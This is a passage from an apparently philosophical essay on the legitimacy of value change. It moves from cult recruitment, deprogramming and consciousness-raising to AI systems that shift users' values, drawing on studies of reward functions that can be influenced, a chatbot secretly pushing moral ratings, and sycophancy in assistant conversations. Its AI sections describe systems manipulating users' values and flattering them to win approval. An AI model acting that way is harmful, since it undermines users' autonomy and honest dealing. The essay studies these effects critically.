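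The comparison with Graham is weak, because his audiences included already committed Christians and people who had come with a friend for the evening. Those who agree to stay at a religious centre for a weekend are presumably more curious. The critics are right, though, that a low rate doesn't disprove their main charge. Barker's figures refute the claim that hardly anyone could resist the workshops, but they don't show how the church influenced the few who joined.

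### Why a success rate can't settle the matter

A persuasion method's success rate does not by itself show whether it is exploitative. A swindler who writes to 10,000 people and gets money from five has swindled those five, although his success rate is only 0.05%. A lecturer who shows a class a sound proof may convince everyone in the room without exploiting anyone.

The important question is why people joined. Suppose researchers randomly assigned volunteers to two workshops, one where everyone slept well and one where everyone slept four hours a night. If 3% of the rested volunteers and 10% of the tired ones joined, and tiredness put nobody off, then seven in ten of the tired volunteers who joined would not have joined if they had slept well. If 10% joined from both workshops, tiredness made no difference to the number who joined. A single overall rate of 10%, such as Barker's, is consistent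 with either result.

Richardson thinks that critics of the new religions ignore recruits' own dispositions or recast an interest in exotic religions as a vulnerability. This is a fair complaint, but a disposition to join doesn't rule out an exploit, since swindlers also look for people who are likely to respond. To tell, we would need to know whether the recruiters appealed, for example, to a person's curiosity about God or to her fear of being alone.

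In Galanter's study, those who joined accepted the church's creed no more than those who had dropped out late in the sequence, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside the group. This may mean that loneliness, rather than the creed, decided who joined. It could equally be that both were just as convinced, but those who dropped out had more to lose, such as a family they would have had to neglect. Having less to lose is a perfectly good reason to accept a demanding way of life. We can't tell from the figures which explanation is correct, because Galanter measured how strong people's ties were and not how they reasoned about them.

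Reports of how members fared have the same limitation. Richardson cites many studies in which new religions seemed to do people good, for example by reducing distress and illegal drug use. Such changes are better evidence than a convert's approval of her own conversion, since most people outside the group also regard them as benefits. They show that membership can help someone, but not that the group gave her good grounds for its values. A placebo can likewise relieve a patient's pain even if the doctor didn't tell her the truth.

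### Deception about what one is joining

Whatever one concludes about the workshops, some recruiters plainly wronged people by withholding important information about the church. Sexton reports from Barker's book that 18% of American members realised only after joining that it was Moon's church. Recruiters also flattered guests and kept them constantly busy.

Such deception wrongs people by misleading them about facts, much as the forger does, and a critic can show this without taking a view on whether Moon was the Messiah. It also wrongs people whose values never change. Suppose a guest accepts an invitation to what he thinks is a community project, is bored by the lectures and goes home on Sunday. He was still tricked into giving up a weekend. An honest recruiter, however, might use every other technique on the list.

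Disclosing the truth later doesn't fully repair the deception. In a 1988 California Supreme Court case, two former members said that recruiters had denied any connection with the Unification Church until they were already attached to the group. The court allowed them to sue for fraud, and held that freedom of religion didn't protect the church from the claim. A person who learns the truth on the first evening judges it by the values she arrived with, but after weeks of friendship and teaching she may judge it partly by values she acquired while the group was lying to her.

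Deception about the church's identity doesn't explain most conversions, however. If 18% of members didn't know which church they were joining, the rest presumably did. They may still have been misled about the work or the hours, but a critic who thinks the church exploited them has to find some other fault.

### Zablocki and the cost of leaving

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki looks for that fault in what happens to members after they join. His theory tries to explain how a group turns some of them into "deployable agents", who go on obeying when nobody is watching. It doesn't try to explain recruitment, because he grants that charismatic leaders can attract followers by ordinary means.

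Zablocki describes a sequence similar to Lifton's. The group strips a member of her old identity, leads her to identify with its other members, and takes her through a symbolic death and rebirth. It alternates attacks with affection and has her confess repeatedly. If this succeeds, she accepts whatever the leader currently teaches, and her self-esteem depends on belonging. Leaving then becomes very hard. Zablocki calls this difficulty her "exit costs" and proposes to measure it by the size of the bribe that would get her to leave.

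This changes which evidence is relevant. The number of people who walk away from a weekend workshop doesn't measure the exit costs for someone who has been a member for five years. Zablocki argues that even high turnover among members proves little, because an organisation may lose most of its recruits and keep a small, very committed core. Researchers would have to measure each person's exit costs before and after the process to see whether they rose.

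Leaving such groups can be hard even for people who grew up in them and were never recruited. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) describes interviews in which former members raised in these groups had found leaving harder than recruits did, mainly because it meant breaking with their parents. Even so, Barker found that a large majority of the first children born to Unification members had left.

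Someone who would lose a great deal by leaving a group isn't necessarily trapped in it. A happily married woman might refuse any sum to leave her husband, as might a nun to leave a convent she loves. One way to distinguish devotion from a trap is to ask whether a member would stay if the penalties for leaving disappeared, so that she could keep her friends, see her children and recover the savings she handed over. If she would leave, the penalties are keeping her in the group; otherwise, her values are. A critic can apply this test without judging the group's doctrine, but it gives no grounds for objection if the group has changed her values so thoroughly that she would stay anyway.

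Zablocki has another test that could help. He says that members who obey uncritically change their minds soon after their leader does, whereas among people who simply agree, sometimes the leader changes first and sometimes the follower does. This test too is neutral about doctrine, but people also follow those they have good reason to trust. If a doctor tells his patients to stop taking a drug because new trials show that it is dangerous, they will all change their minds shortly after he does. To call their obedience uncritical, one has to know whether they would notice if he stopped deserving their trust. The New York Review of Books's account of Chris Edwards's seven months in the Unification Church suggests how a group can keep its members from noticing. It describes him as sleepless, overworked and in the habit of chanting "Smash out Satan!" to himself whenever he felt a doubt.

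Zablocki calls brainwashing an "ethically neutral" process of persuasion, and says that distinguishing it from religious conversion matters only to someone who has decided that one is bad and the other good. This neutrality makes his theory easier to test, but it also means that a researcher who found all the effects it predicts in a group would still have to explain why the group was wrong to produce them.

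His opponents and allies have moved closer together than their language suggests. Zablocki denies that brainwashing destroys free will. Kent and Lindquist quote Janja Lalich, a sociologist and former member of a political cult, who uses "bounded choice" to mean that members make real decisions within a very narrow range of options. They also report that Barker interviewed a woman whom a group had groomed to become a suicide bomber, and concluded that social influences had controlled her mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". Barker had objected to applying such terms to people who spent a weekend at a workshop, and that objection still stands.

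### Consciousness-raising groups

If intense group influence makes a change of values suspect, some changes that many people admire are suspect too. In 1968, Kathie Sarachild of New York Radical Women drew up a programme for feminist consciousness-raising. A small group of women would meet, often weekly and in someone's home, to discuss a question such as whether they would prefer a son or a daughter. Each woman answered in turn from her own life, and then the group compared the answers and looked for what they had in common. A woman who had thought that a good wife puts her husband's career first might come to believe that her own work mattered as much as his.

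The groups had several things in common with thought reform. Members spoke about intimate matters in front of others, received warm support for doing so, and learned new words, such as "sexism", to redescribe their past. Some feminists compared the practice to the meetings at which Chinese peasants had "spoken bitterness" against their landlords during the revolution. Sarachild's programme listed ways of resisting consciousness, including the belief that one has found an adequate personal solution. Members could therefore tell a woman who said she was content at home that her contentment was a form of resistance. This resembles "doctrine over person", one of eight themes Lifton found in totalist groups, in which doctrine takes priority over a member's own experience.

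We can tell the two apart without deciding whether feminism is correct by looking at how much of a member's life the group controlled. The encyclopedia article *Extreme Influence* lists four features that distinguish coercive persuasion from other kinds of training: it attacks a person's sense of self, uses an organised group of peers, presses people to conform, and manipulates their whole social environment. Consciousness-raising used a group of peers, and some groups pressed their members to conform. But a woman went home after two or three hours to people who often disagreed with everything she had heard, and she had time to think it over. Most groups also tried to relieve women's self-blame, whereas Chinese interrogators tried to increase prisoners' guilt.

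It also matters whether what members say can change what the group believes. Consciousness-raising groups were supposed to treat members' memories as the evidence, whereas a Chinese prisoner's memories counted only when they supported the official view of his crimes. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), retells the story of Wendy Sanford, who had blamed herself for her misery after her son's birth until she heard other women discuss postnatal depression. The term helped her recognise something that had really happened to her, and doctors could confirm that the condition exists. A group that dismissed a member's contentment as resistance departed from its own method and moved closer to thought reform.

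Leaving usually had few consequences, though not always. The feminist Jo Freeman wrote in 1976 about "trashing", in which women in the movement attacked a member's character until she withdrew or collapsed. Critics should therefore judge particular groups and not whole movements, because some feminist groups may have treated their members worse than some new religions did.

Intensity alone doesn't separate the good cases from the bad. A Trappist monk rises in the night to pray, confesses his faults, obeys his abbot and rarely sees his family. But the Catholic Church makes a novice wait at least a year before taking temporary vows, and normally at least three more before permanent ones. He knows from the start what the monastery wants him to become, and he has years to leave without breaking a permanent vow. Nadia's hosts ask for much less, but they give her only a week.

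These differences make consciousness-raising closer to moral persuasion than to thought reform, but they don't show that its conclusions were right. A group of divorced men could also meet once a week, take turns describing how their wives treated them, find a common pattern and learn a new vocabulary for it. They would go home afterwards, and anyone could leave the group. Some of them might come to despise women, yet by every feature discussed so far, their meetings would be as respectable as the women's.

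Some of what the men believe can be criticized on ordinary factual grounds. Eight angry ex-husbands are a bad sample for conclusions about women in general, and surveys might show that they are wrong. Women who joined consciousness-raising groups weren't a random sample either, but much of what they reported, such as unequal pay, was a matter of public record. Anyone who goes beyond such facts, and thinks that the women learned to value something worth valuing while the men learned to despise people who don't deserve it, is judging the values themselves.

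### Deprogramming

Reactions to deprogramming help show whether people object to a method or only to the beliefs it produces. In the 1970s and 1980s, some parents paid deprogrammers, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, to seize their adult children and hold them until they renounced their new religion. Barker reports that deprogrammers locked people up, and that in 1987 a court convicted a committee member of a British anti-cult group of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist. In the United States, parents also sought court orders giving them custody of their adult children.

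The table compares involuntary deprogramming with the other cases.

| Feature | Chinese prison | Unification Church | Consciousness-raising group | Involuntary deprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to leave | None | Yes, under pressure to stay | Yes | None until the person recants |
| Knowledge of who wants the change | Yes | Some recruits lacked it | Yes | Yes |
| Contact with people who disagree | None | Little during workshops | Daily | None from the person's own group |
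| How the influencers may treat an objection | As proof of guilt | As Satan's influence | As resistance | As proof of brainwashing |

In these respects, deprogramming resembles the Chinese prison more than the conversions it was meant to undo. Someone who condemns the church for keeping recruits away from their families, but approves when a family locks a recruit away from her church, is objecting to the church's beliefs rather than to isolation.

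A defender can reply that deprogrammers restore a person's old values rather than impose new ones. But this assumes the old values are more truly hers, which is doubtful if she has lived by the new ones for years. The same argument would also have justified kidnapping women from feminist groups at their husbands' request. A better defence is that deprogrammers told members facts their group had concealed. This was often true, but it justifies offering members the facts, not confining them. Some counsellors later presented such facts only to members who had agreed to meet them.

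Deprogramming has also affected the evidence about brainwashing. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, found that supporters of the brainwashing thesis relied mainly on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Research repeatedly showed that people who had left on their own condemned their old groups less than deprogrammed members did. Richardson infers that deprogrammers teach people to describe their past as brainwashing. This would be an example of what Edwards noticed in his converts, who learned from their church what their experience should have been like.

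There are other explanations. Parents may have hired deprogrammers mainly when a group was treating their child badly, so those members had more to condemn. Or people who left quietly may have been slower to admit that they had wasted years. Current members' accounts are no more neutral. Kent and Lindquist quote Barker's observation that people in strict groups often insist they feel freer than before they joined. On Paul's analysis of transformative experience, a successful change of values would lead them to say roughly that. Former and current members can both report reliably on checkable matters, such as how long they slept, who held their money and what happened to those who asked to leave.

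Public opinion in those years rarely depended on such details. Barker describes a 1979 survey of Washington residents that included an invented cult in its list of religious movements. More than a quarter of respondents expressed an unfavourable view of it, and almost a third were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families. Anti-cult publications had not featured the People's Temple before November 1978, when more than 900 of its members died at Jonestown in Guyana, some shot as they tried to escape. Its leader, Jim Jones, was an ordained minister of the Disciples of Christ, a long-established American church.

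## Changes of values caused by AI systems

An AI system can change people's values even if nobody involved wants it to, whereas recruiters for the Unification Church knew that they were trying to change people's values. Developers often train such a system by scoring its behaviour with a number, called a reward, and adjusting it to do more of what scores well. If the reward depends on how much users approve afterwards, the system can score higher by giving people more of what they already value or by changing their values so that they are easier to please.

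### Two evenings of videos

Suppose a video service picks one programme for Nadia on each of two evenings. At first she has no concern for animals. If the first evening's programme contains scenes from a pig farm, she will care about pigs by the second evening. Otherwise her values stay the same. Nothing on the second evening changes her values. The table gives her ratings out of 10.

| Programme | Rating by her old values | Rating by her new values |
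|---|---|---|
| Cookery show | 5 | 1 |
| Cookery show with a short farm scene | 3 | 4 |
| Film about pig farms | 0 | 9 |

The designers have to decide which of Nadia's values to use when they score the service. They could use the values she holds at the start, at the end, or on each evening.

| Plan | By her initial values | By her final values | By her values on each evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery show twice | 5 + 5 = **10** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
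| Farm scene, then film | 3 + 0 = 3 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 3 + 9 = **12** |
| Film twice | 0 + 0 = 0 | 9 + 9 = **18** | 0 + 9 = 9 |

Each way of scoring favours a different plan, and none of the other six possible pairs of programmes ever comes out best. Scoring by Nadia's initial values favours leaving her as she is. Scoring by her final values favours showing the film at once, because her boredom on the first evening no longer counts once she has changed. Scoring each evening by her values at the time favours the short farm scene, because it changes her with the smallest loss of points. It loses 2 points on the first evening and gains 4 on the second.

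Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem its formal treatment. One of them, Stuart Russell, had already warned in 2019 that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Their model adapts a standard one, the Markov decision process, in which a system takes an action, the state of the world changes and the system receives a reward. In their version, the reward R also depends on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. If aₜ is the action at step t, θ₀ the person's state at the start and θₙ her state at the end, the three ways of scoring are, leaving out the state of the world:

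- initial reward: the sum of R(aₜ, θ₀) over all steps;
- final reward: the sum of R(aₜ, θₙ) over all steps;
- real-time reward: the sum of R(aₜ, θₜ) over all steps.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" calls a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no way of behaving is best by every set of values the person could come to hold. In its main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at +100. Real-time reward scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step, so the system loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one. With three steps or more, it therefore gets the highest total by converting him.

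Existing systems resemble these cases to some extent. Companies often train recommender systems on clicks, which reflect what users want at the time. Developers train many chatbots on people's judgments of finished answers, which Carroll and colleagues compare to final reward. That would help explain why chatbots flatter people, since an answer that wins approval through flattery scores as well as one that deserves it.

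### Why no scoring rule settles the matter

Scoring by initial values gives a system no credit for winning someone over, but it can trap people in the values they started with. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user called Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages them, although he might have come to question them without it. Scoring by initial values can even favour changing someone. In a case adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into becoming a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he is.

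The numbers also don't show whether a change is good. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence on Bob seem welcome. Likewise, if Nadia had begun by caring about animals and the programmes had made her indifferent to them, only the programme names in the tables would need to change. So someone who approves of one change and not the other must be relying on something outside the model.

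Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One uses the values the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. Another maximises real-time reward but forbids any departure from that development. A third treats one set of values as correct, which assumes an answer to the question in dispute. They also propose their own objective, which allows a system to influence someone only if every set of values she could hold rates the result at least as highly as inaction. This protects her whichever of those values she holds, but it often rules out all influence. For example, if Nadia would have watched the cookery show twice without the service's influence, her old values give that plan 10 points and every other plan less, so the service must leave her alone.

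A system that plans less far ahead has less incentive to change people. If the video service considered one evening at a time and used the values Nadia held that evening, it would show her the cookery show, because the benefit of changing her comes a day later. But short planning can encourage other harmful influence. Misleading headlines win clicks immediately but lose readers' trust over time, and only a system that plans further ahead will take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer planning.

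### A limit on how far and how fast

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people value and propose to limit by how much. They compare the average path a person's preferences would take with the system to the path they would take under some baseline. Let D(t) be the distance between the two paths at step t. A way of behaving is acceptable only if

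- D(t) is never greater than a maximum δ;
- the sum of D(t) over all steps is no greater than a budget B.

The limit δ is meant to control how fast preferences change, but as written it caps the gap from the baseline at every moment, so a slow change must stay as small as a sudden one. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If B is 10 and a chatbot permanently shifts Nadia's preferences by 1, the budget is used up after ten steps, even if the chatbot never influences her again. And because the formula compares averages, it might show no gap if a chatbot tossed a coin to decide whether to push her hard towards or away from caring about animals. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect this, because it compares the probabilities of all the paths her values might take.

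Better formulas could remove these faults, but choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice open, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. Minimal intervention treats Nadia's case and its mirror image alike, since departures in either direction count. But it favors whatever would have happened anyway. If Nadia has already booked a week at the sleepless retreat, the baseline includes the retreat's effects on her, and talking her out of going would use up the chatbot's budget.

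If the baseline is a human tutor, the chatbot may influence Nadia about as much as a tutor would. We then have to specify which tutor, because her friend and the herders would lead her in different directions. A chatbot can also depart from the baseline by influencing her too little, for example by staying silent when the tutor would have changed her mind. So any baseline assumes a view about which way of developing is acceptable.

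Kanwal and Tran largely concede this. They say that a baseline without intervention fails when people's existing preferences involve structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. Without this exception, a limit on influence would protect a slaveholder's contempt as much as Nadia's affection for her dog. But to apply it, someone has to decide which preferences are harmful.

The limit also doesn't account for what causes a change. One true fact about pigs might change Nadia's values a lot, while months of flattery might change them only a little. Kanwal and Tran partly deal with this by adding other constraints. One forbids a system from making a person's factual beliefs less accurate, but they say it doesn't apply to moral disagreement. Another requires that the person not regret what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with, so a change would pass if it led her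 to approve of it.

### The Hong Kong experiment

These models assume that a system can change what people value. Some of the most direct evidence that a chatbot can at least change moral judgments comes from an experiment by Teng and colleagues in Hong Kong, in which a chatbot had hidden instructions to push moral ratings up or down. Ratings on a nine-point scale moved in the direction of each push, and the change was still there when 47 of the 53 participants answered again two weeks later. For the control scenes, the mean rating among those 47 barely moved, from 5.58 before the chat to 5.55 after it and 5.38 two weeks later.

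The chatbot tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones, so some of the change may be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be followed by ones closer to the average. Someone who would usually rate a scene 6 may happen to give it an 8, and her next rating will probably be lower even if nobody tries to persuade her.

Teng and colleagues checked for regression to the mean by dividing the control scenes into those with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings had changed significantly the second time, but ratings of the scenes the chatbot discussed had, so regression probably doesn't explain the immediate effect.

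The result after two weeks is less secure. Between the second and third ratings, scores for the high-rated control scenes fell significantly, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. Scores for the scenes that the chatbot had pushed down stayed about level. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between the two groups narrowed, and they don't report how much of it remained. A stronger design would have assigned directions at random, so that the chatbot pushed some people who had answered 7 towards leniency and others towards strictness.

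The researchers also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuading chatbot and the control chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can find a car dealer likeable and convincing while knowing that he wants to sell them a car. Teng and colleagues don't report asking participants whether they thought the chatbot was steering them. Failing to find a difference among 53 people also doesn't show that there was none.

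The researchers meant to hide the influence. They instructed the chatbot to act as a neutral ethics coach and never reveal which way it was pushing. But they also told it to raise relevant considerations. To make someone more lenient, it was to bring up motives, the pressure of the situation and whether the harm could be undone; to make someone stricter, it was to bring up foreseeable harm, the duties of the person's role and neglected alternatives. These conversations count as manipulation if manipulation is hidden influence. Yet many of them, in both directions, might meet Kelters's requirement that a real reason cause the change.

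Participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, and these ratings changed less consistently. Two weeks after the chatbot pushed participants towards strictness, the mean rating had risen from 3.23 to 4.25. Pushes towards leniency had no significant effect, so people who had come to judge an act less immoral still wanted about as much punishment for it. The researchers point out that they had instructed the chatbot to influence only the ratings of immorality, and that punishment is a separate judgment. One would also expect this pattern if participants had reconsidered a particular scene without changing their values.

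Teng and colleagues suggest that persuasion by AI may last longer than influence by other people, citing a study in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. But the canvassing trials in the United States found that conversations between people had effects that lasted for months.

### A million and a half conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for distorted value judgments in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations and summarise the patterns. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

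The research mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, this means that a user hands moral questions over to the assistant. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In these, users typically asked repeatedly whether they had been wrong in a quarrel or whether their partner was abusive. The assistant gave firm verdicts, which users usually accepted without argument.

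Sharma and colleagues also looked for actual distortion. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no clear case of a distorted value judgment. They stress that this doesn't show there were none, because their method depends on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation. The method is least likely to detect the deepest changes, since a user who has fully adopted the assistant's values won't see the change as harmful.

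Their coding rules have to distinguish users who adopt the assistant's values from users who have learned something about morality. A conversation counts as severe if the user systematically treats the assistant's moral judgment as better than her own, for example by asking it to tell her what her values should be. A single confident answer about an important decision can be enough for a moderate rating. In one of their examples, a user who wants to study art asks about her parents' wish that she study engineering, and the assistant tells her they are right and she should listen to them.

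The rules exempt education and "genuine exploration with integration". They also treat a user who keeps questioning the assistant as clarifying her own values. So if Nadia argued with a chatbot for an hour and came to agree with it about pigs, the coders would probably count this as learning. If she kept asking it what was right and accepted every answer, they would see potential for distortion. They would reach the same verdicts in the mirror case.

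This test assumes that people have values of their own before the conversation and can find them by reflection. Sharma and colleagues say that each person must discover her values for herself, and compare their view to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's approach. Their view suits the student who already knows she wants to study art better than it suits someone acquiring a new basic value, who may have nothing to discover yet. Arguing back isn't a reliable sign of learning either. Nadia might object for three nights at the retreat before exhaustion wears her down, and she might rightly accept a wise friend's advice without objecting.

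The rules are also more lenient towards influence that confirms values than towards influence that changes them. If a man despises his neighbours and the assistant agrees with his judgments, that doesn't count as value distortion unless the assistant adds confident verdicts of its own. The researchers also excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because they think an assistant should not empower harmful aims. This is reasonable, but it means their standard is not only whether influence is true to a person's own values.

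The study also covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of approving ratings than average, so training a system directly on such ratings might encourage it to give moral verdicts.

Developers usually train AI systems with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to invite such verdicts and similar responses. They generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers contained about as many of these responses as the generated answers did on average, so in this test the preference model neither encouraged the behaviour much nor reliably discouraged it. An incentive visible in users' ratings therefore need not carry over fully into training,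 although the researchers caution that their conversations don't represent ordinary use.

### Opinions and basic values

Other studies show that AI can change opinions, but few of them measure basic values. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello et al., 2024) used personalised conversations with GPT-4 to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. These are factual beliefs, so one can check whether the new belief is more accurate. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 was more persuasive on political issues than human debaters when it had personal information about the people it was debating. Someone's view of a policy usually combines values with beliefs about the policy's effects, so a changed view doesn't reveal which of these changed.

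A change in what people do may not show a change in their values. If a chatbot persuaded someone to give money to a charity, her donation would be stronger evidence of such a change than a survey answer, but she might already have cared about the cause and learned only that her money would help.

Writing assistants can influence people without presenting an argument. In *Co-writing with opinionated language models affects users' views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), people wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of a question. According to Sharma and colleagues, this shifted the opinions in their texts. Teng and colleagues report that *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) found that attitudes shifted even when people were warned about the bias. If so, disclosing an influence may make it less hidden without weakening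 it.

One possible explanation is that people adjust their attitudes to match what they have just done. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, and that this happens mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. Someone who accepts a writing assistant's sentence about a policy she has hardly considered may take that sentence for her own opinion. By the same reasoning, a value she has held firmly for years should be harder for the assistant to change.

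Studies of personal advice come closer to everyday moral judgment. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) state their main result in their title, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied people who discussed real quarrels with a chatbot that flattered them. Sharma and colleagues report that these people became less willing to make peace. They may have come to value reconciliation less. But they may equally have become convinced that the other person was to blame, and then hearing the other side might restore their willingness.

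Researchers could separate these possibilities by testing whether a change outlasts the beliefs that came with it. Suppose a chatbot makes someone more lenient towards the manager who promoted his relative. The researchers could then tell her that the manager was under no pressure and had better candidates. If she went back to her old rating, the chatbot had probably changed what she believed about the case. If she stayed lenient, they could ask her about favouritism in a hospital or a court. Leniency in all these cases would be better evidence that she now cared less about fairness itself. Teng and colleagues asked only about the same eight scenes.

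### Influence without intention

Researchers intended the Hong Kong chatbot to persuade and wrote its instructions accordingly. Perhaps nobody intended the video service to change Nadia. Its designers wanted her to enjoy her evenings, and the change resulted from training. Many definitions of manipulation seem not to apply to the video service, since Noggle, Barnhill and Hanna all define manipulation by what someone intends or tries to do.

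It is disputed whether AI systems have intentions, so the intention may not be found in the system itself. The video service could work as described with only a table of programmes and scores.

Selection can produce a trait because of its effects, even when no one intends them. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female wasps, so males try to mate with them and carry off their pollen. The orchids don't intend to fool the wasps, but the resemblance evolved because orchids that attracted more wasps left more offspring. Training can similarly preserve behaviour because of its effect on people. The video service shows the farm scene because changing Nadia raises its score. If the change had lowered the score, training would have led the service to show something else.

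Carroll and colleagues distinguish influencing someone's values from having an incentive to influence them. By their definition, a system influences someone's values if those values develop differently than they would have without its actions. It has an incentive to do so only if every way of behaving that maximizes the chosen score changes how those values develop. A navigation app that happens to take Nadia past a pig farm might influence her values without having an incentive to. A critic can use this distinction without settling whether animals matter, by testing whether the system would still have behaved the same way if the change in Nadia had brought it no reward.

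A positive result would show that the system behaves as it does because the behaviour changes people, but not that the change gave Nadia bad grounds for her new value. A teacher whose school pays her according to her pupils' later enthusiasm has an incentive to change what they care about, and she may do it by teaching them well. To call the farm scene an exploit, one would still have to show that it used a weakness in Nadia's judgment. However, an exploit as defined here doesn't require an intention, so unintended influence could be an exploit even if it isn't manipulation.

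Whether to call it manipulation matters most for assigning blame. On Klenk's account, a manipulator doesn't care whether his method reveals reasons. That describes a company that tries to keep people watching and never asks how its service does so. It is a worse description of a company that looked with reasonable care for effects on people's values and missed them. Nadia may want protection from either company's service, but only the first company has treated her the way Zaire's advertisers treated Zaire.

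## Judging a change of values by how it came about

People who disagree about eating meat can still agree that Nadia's hosts should have let her sleep. This suggests judging a change of values by a process standard, a test of how the change came about, regardless of which values result. If such a standard works, a farmer and a vegetarian could both apply it to Nadia's retreat and reach the same verdict, which would also hold in the mirror case.

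### Three jazz lovers

In a series of posts that includes *1. Premise one*, Ammann (2023) proposes that a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it applies to procedures. Voters can accept a government as legitimate because it won a fair election, even if they think the wrong party won.

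Her examples are three people who come to love jazz.

- Daniel falls asleep at a concert, but he suspects that he is missing something his friend can hear. He spends several weeks listening closely and gradually comes to love the music.
- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it.
- Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books on the subject.

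All three come to like jazz, which is harmless, so a reader who objects to Elsa's case is objecting to how she came to like it. Daniel is an aspirant in Callard's sense and can give up whenever he likes. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meeting, but the cult's methods then took away her control. Ammann finds Finley's case mixed. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, and recommender systems can encourage compulsive viewing, but they interfere with a person's control much less than the cult does.

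She also faults Finley's change because the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations. This doesn't seem to fit her standard, since a company's motives don't by themselves reduce a viewer's power to stop watching. They matter only if they led the company to make stopping harder.

A person has the power to stop only if they are also fit to use it. Nadia's hosts might let her leave on any night, but after three nights with little sleep she is in a poor state to decide whether she should.

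A person can also deliberately make himself crueler. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes the philosopher Alfred Mele's story of Chuck, who tortured animals when he was younger but wasn't wholehearted about it. He set out to become wholehearted, succeeded, and now enjoys killing people. Chuck directed the change himself, so it was legitimate by Ammann's standard. She can accept this, because she doesn't claim that legitimate changes are good. We can condemn Chuck for murder without supposing that anyone manipulated him.

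### Preventing people from changing

Ammann thinks that preventing legitimate changes of values is a harm, as well as causing illegitimate ones, so keeping everyone's values as they are is not the safest policy. A society that keeps people from pursuits that might change them exercises arbitrary power over them and denies them a part in shaping their own lives. She also uses John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should keep room to change their minds even while they act on their best present view.

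This harm can occur without anyone forbidding anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that people who measure what they value tend to lose sight of whatever the measure leaves out. Grade averages let a university compare students across subjects, but students and teachers may then pay less attention to curiosity, and so be less likely to notice that grades don't measure it. An AI system that screens job applications by a firm's current criteria could have a similar effect. A manager who read the applications herself might come across an unusual candidate and revise her idea of what the job needs. In another of Ammann's examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant matches its suggestions to his existing tastes, he is less likely to find a hobby he would have to learn to love.

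It is harder to say when this wrongs George. Any list of suggestions leaves out most hobbies, and he is still free to join a choir. Ammann's appeal to arbitrary power applies much better to a government that bans choirs than to an assistant that never mentions them. Her worry becomes more serious if people rely on such assistants for most of their decisions, because they then have fewer other ways to discover something new.

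### Whether the person would reject the process

Accounts of autonomy offer another process standard. The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire's history determines whether a person is autonomous with respect to it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which amount to the following:

- she didn't resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it;
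- her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Elsa fails the second condition if the drugs inhibited her reflection. Finley passes if Finley would have kept watching after learning how the system chose the videos.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, Christman (1993) extended the account to values and character traits but admitted that two problems remained. The first is that what someone would have done can depend on irrelevant accidents. The second is that a person may hate the way a bad-tempered teacher taught her the piano but still love playing it.

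Under his later version, which Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes from a 2009 book, the pianist can resent her lessons and still be autonomous. The person now has to reflect on the value in light of its history, under a variety of conditions and without distortion. She is autonomous if she wouldn't then feel and judge that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life.

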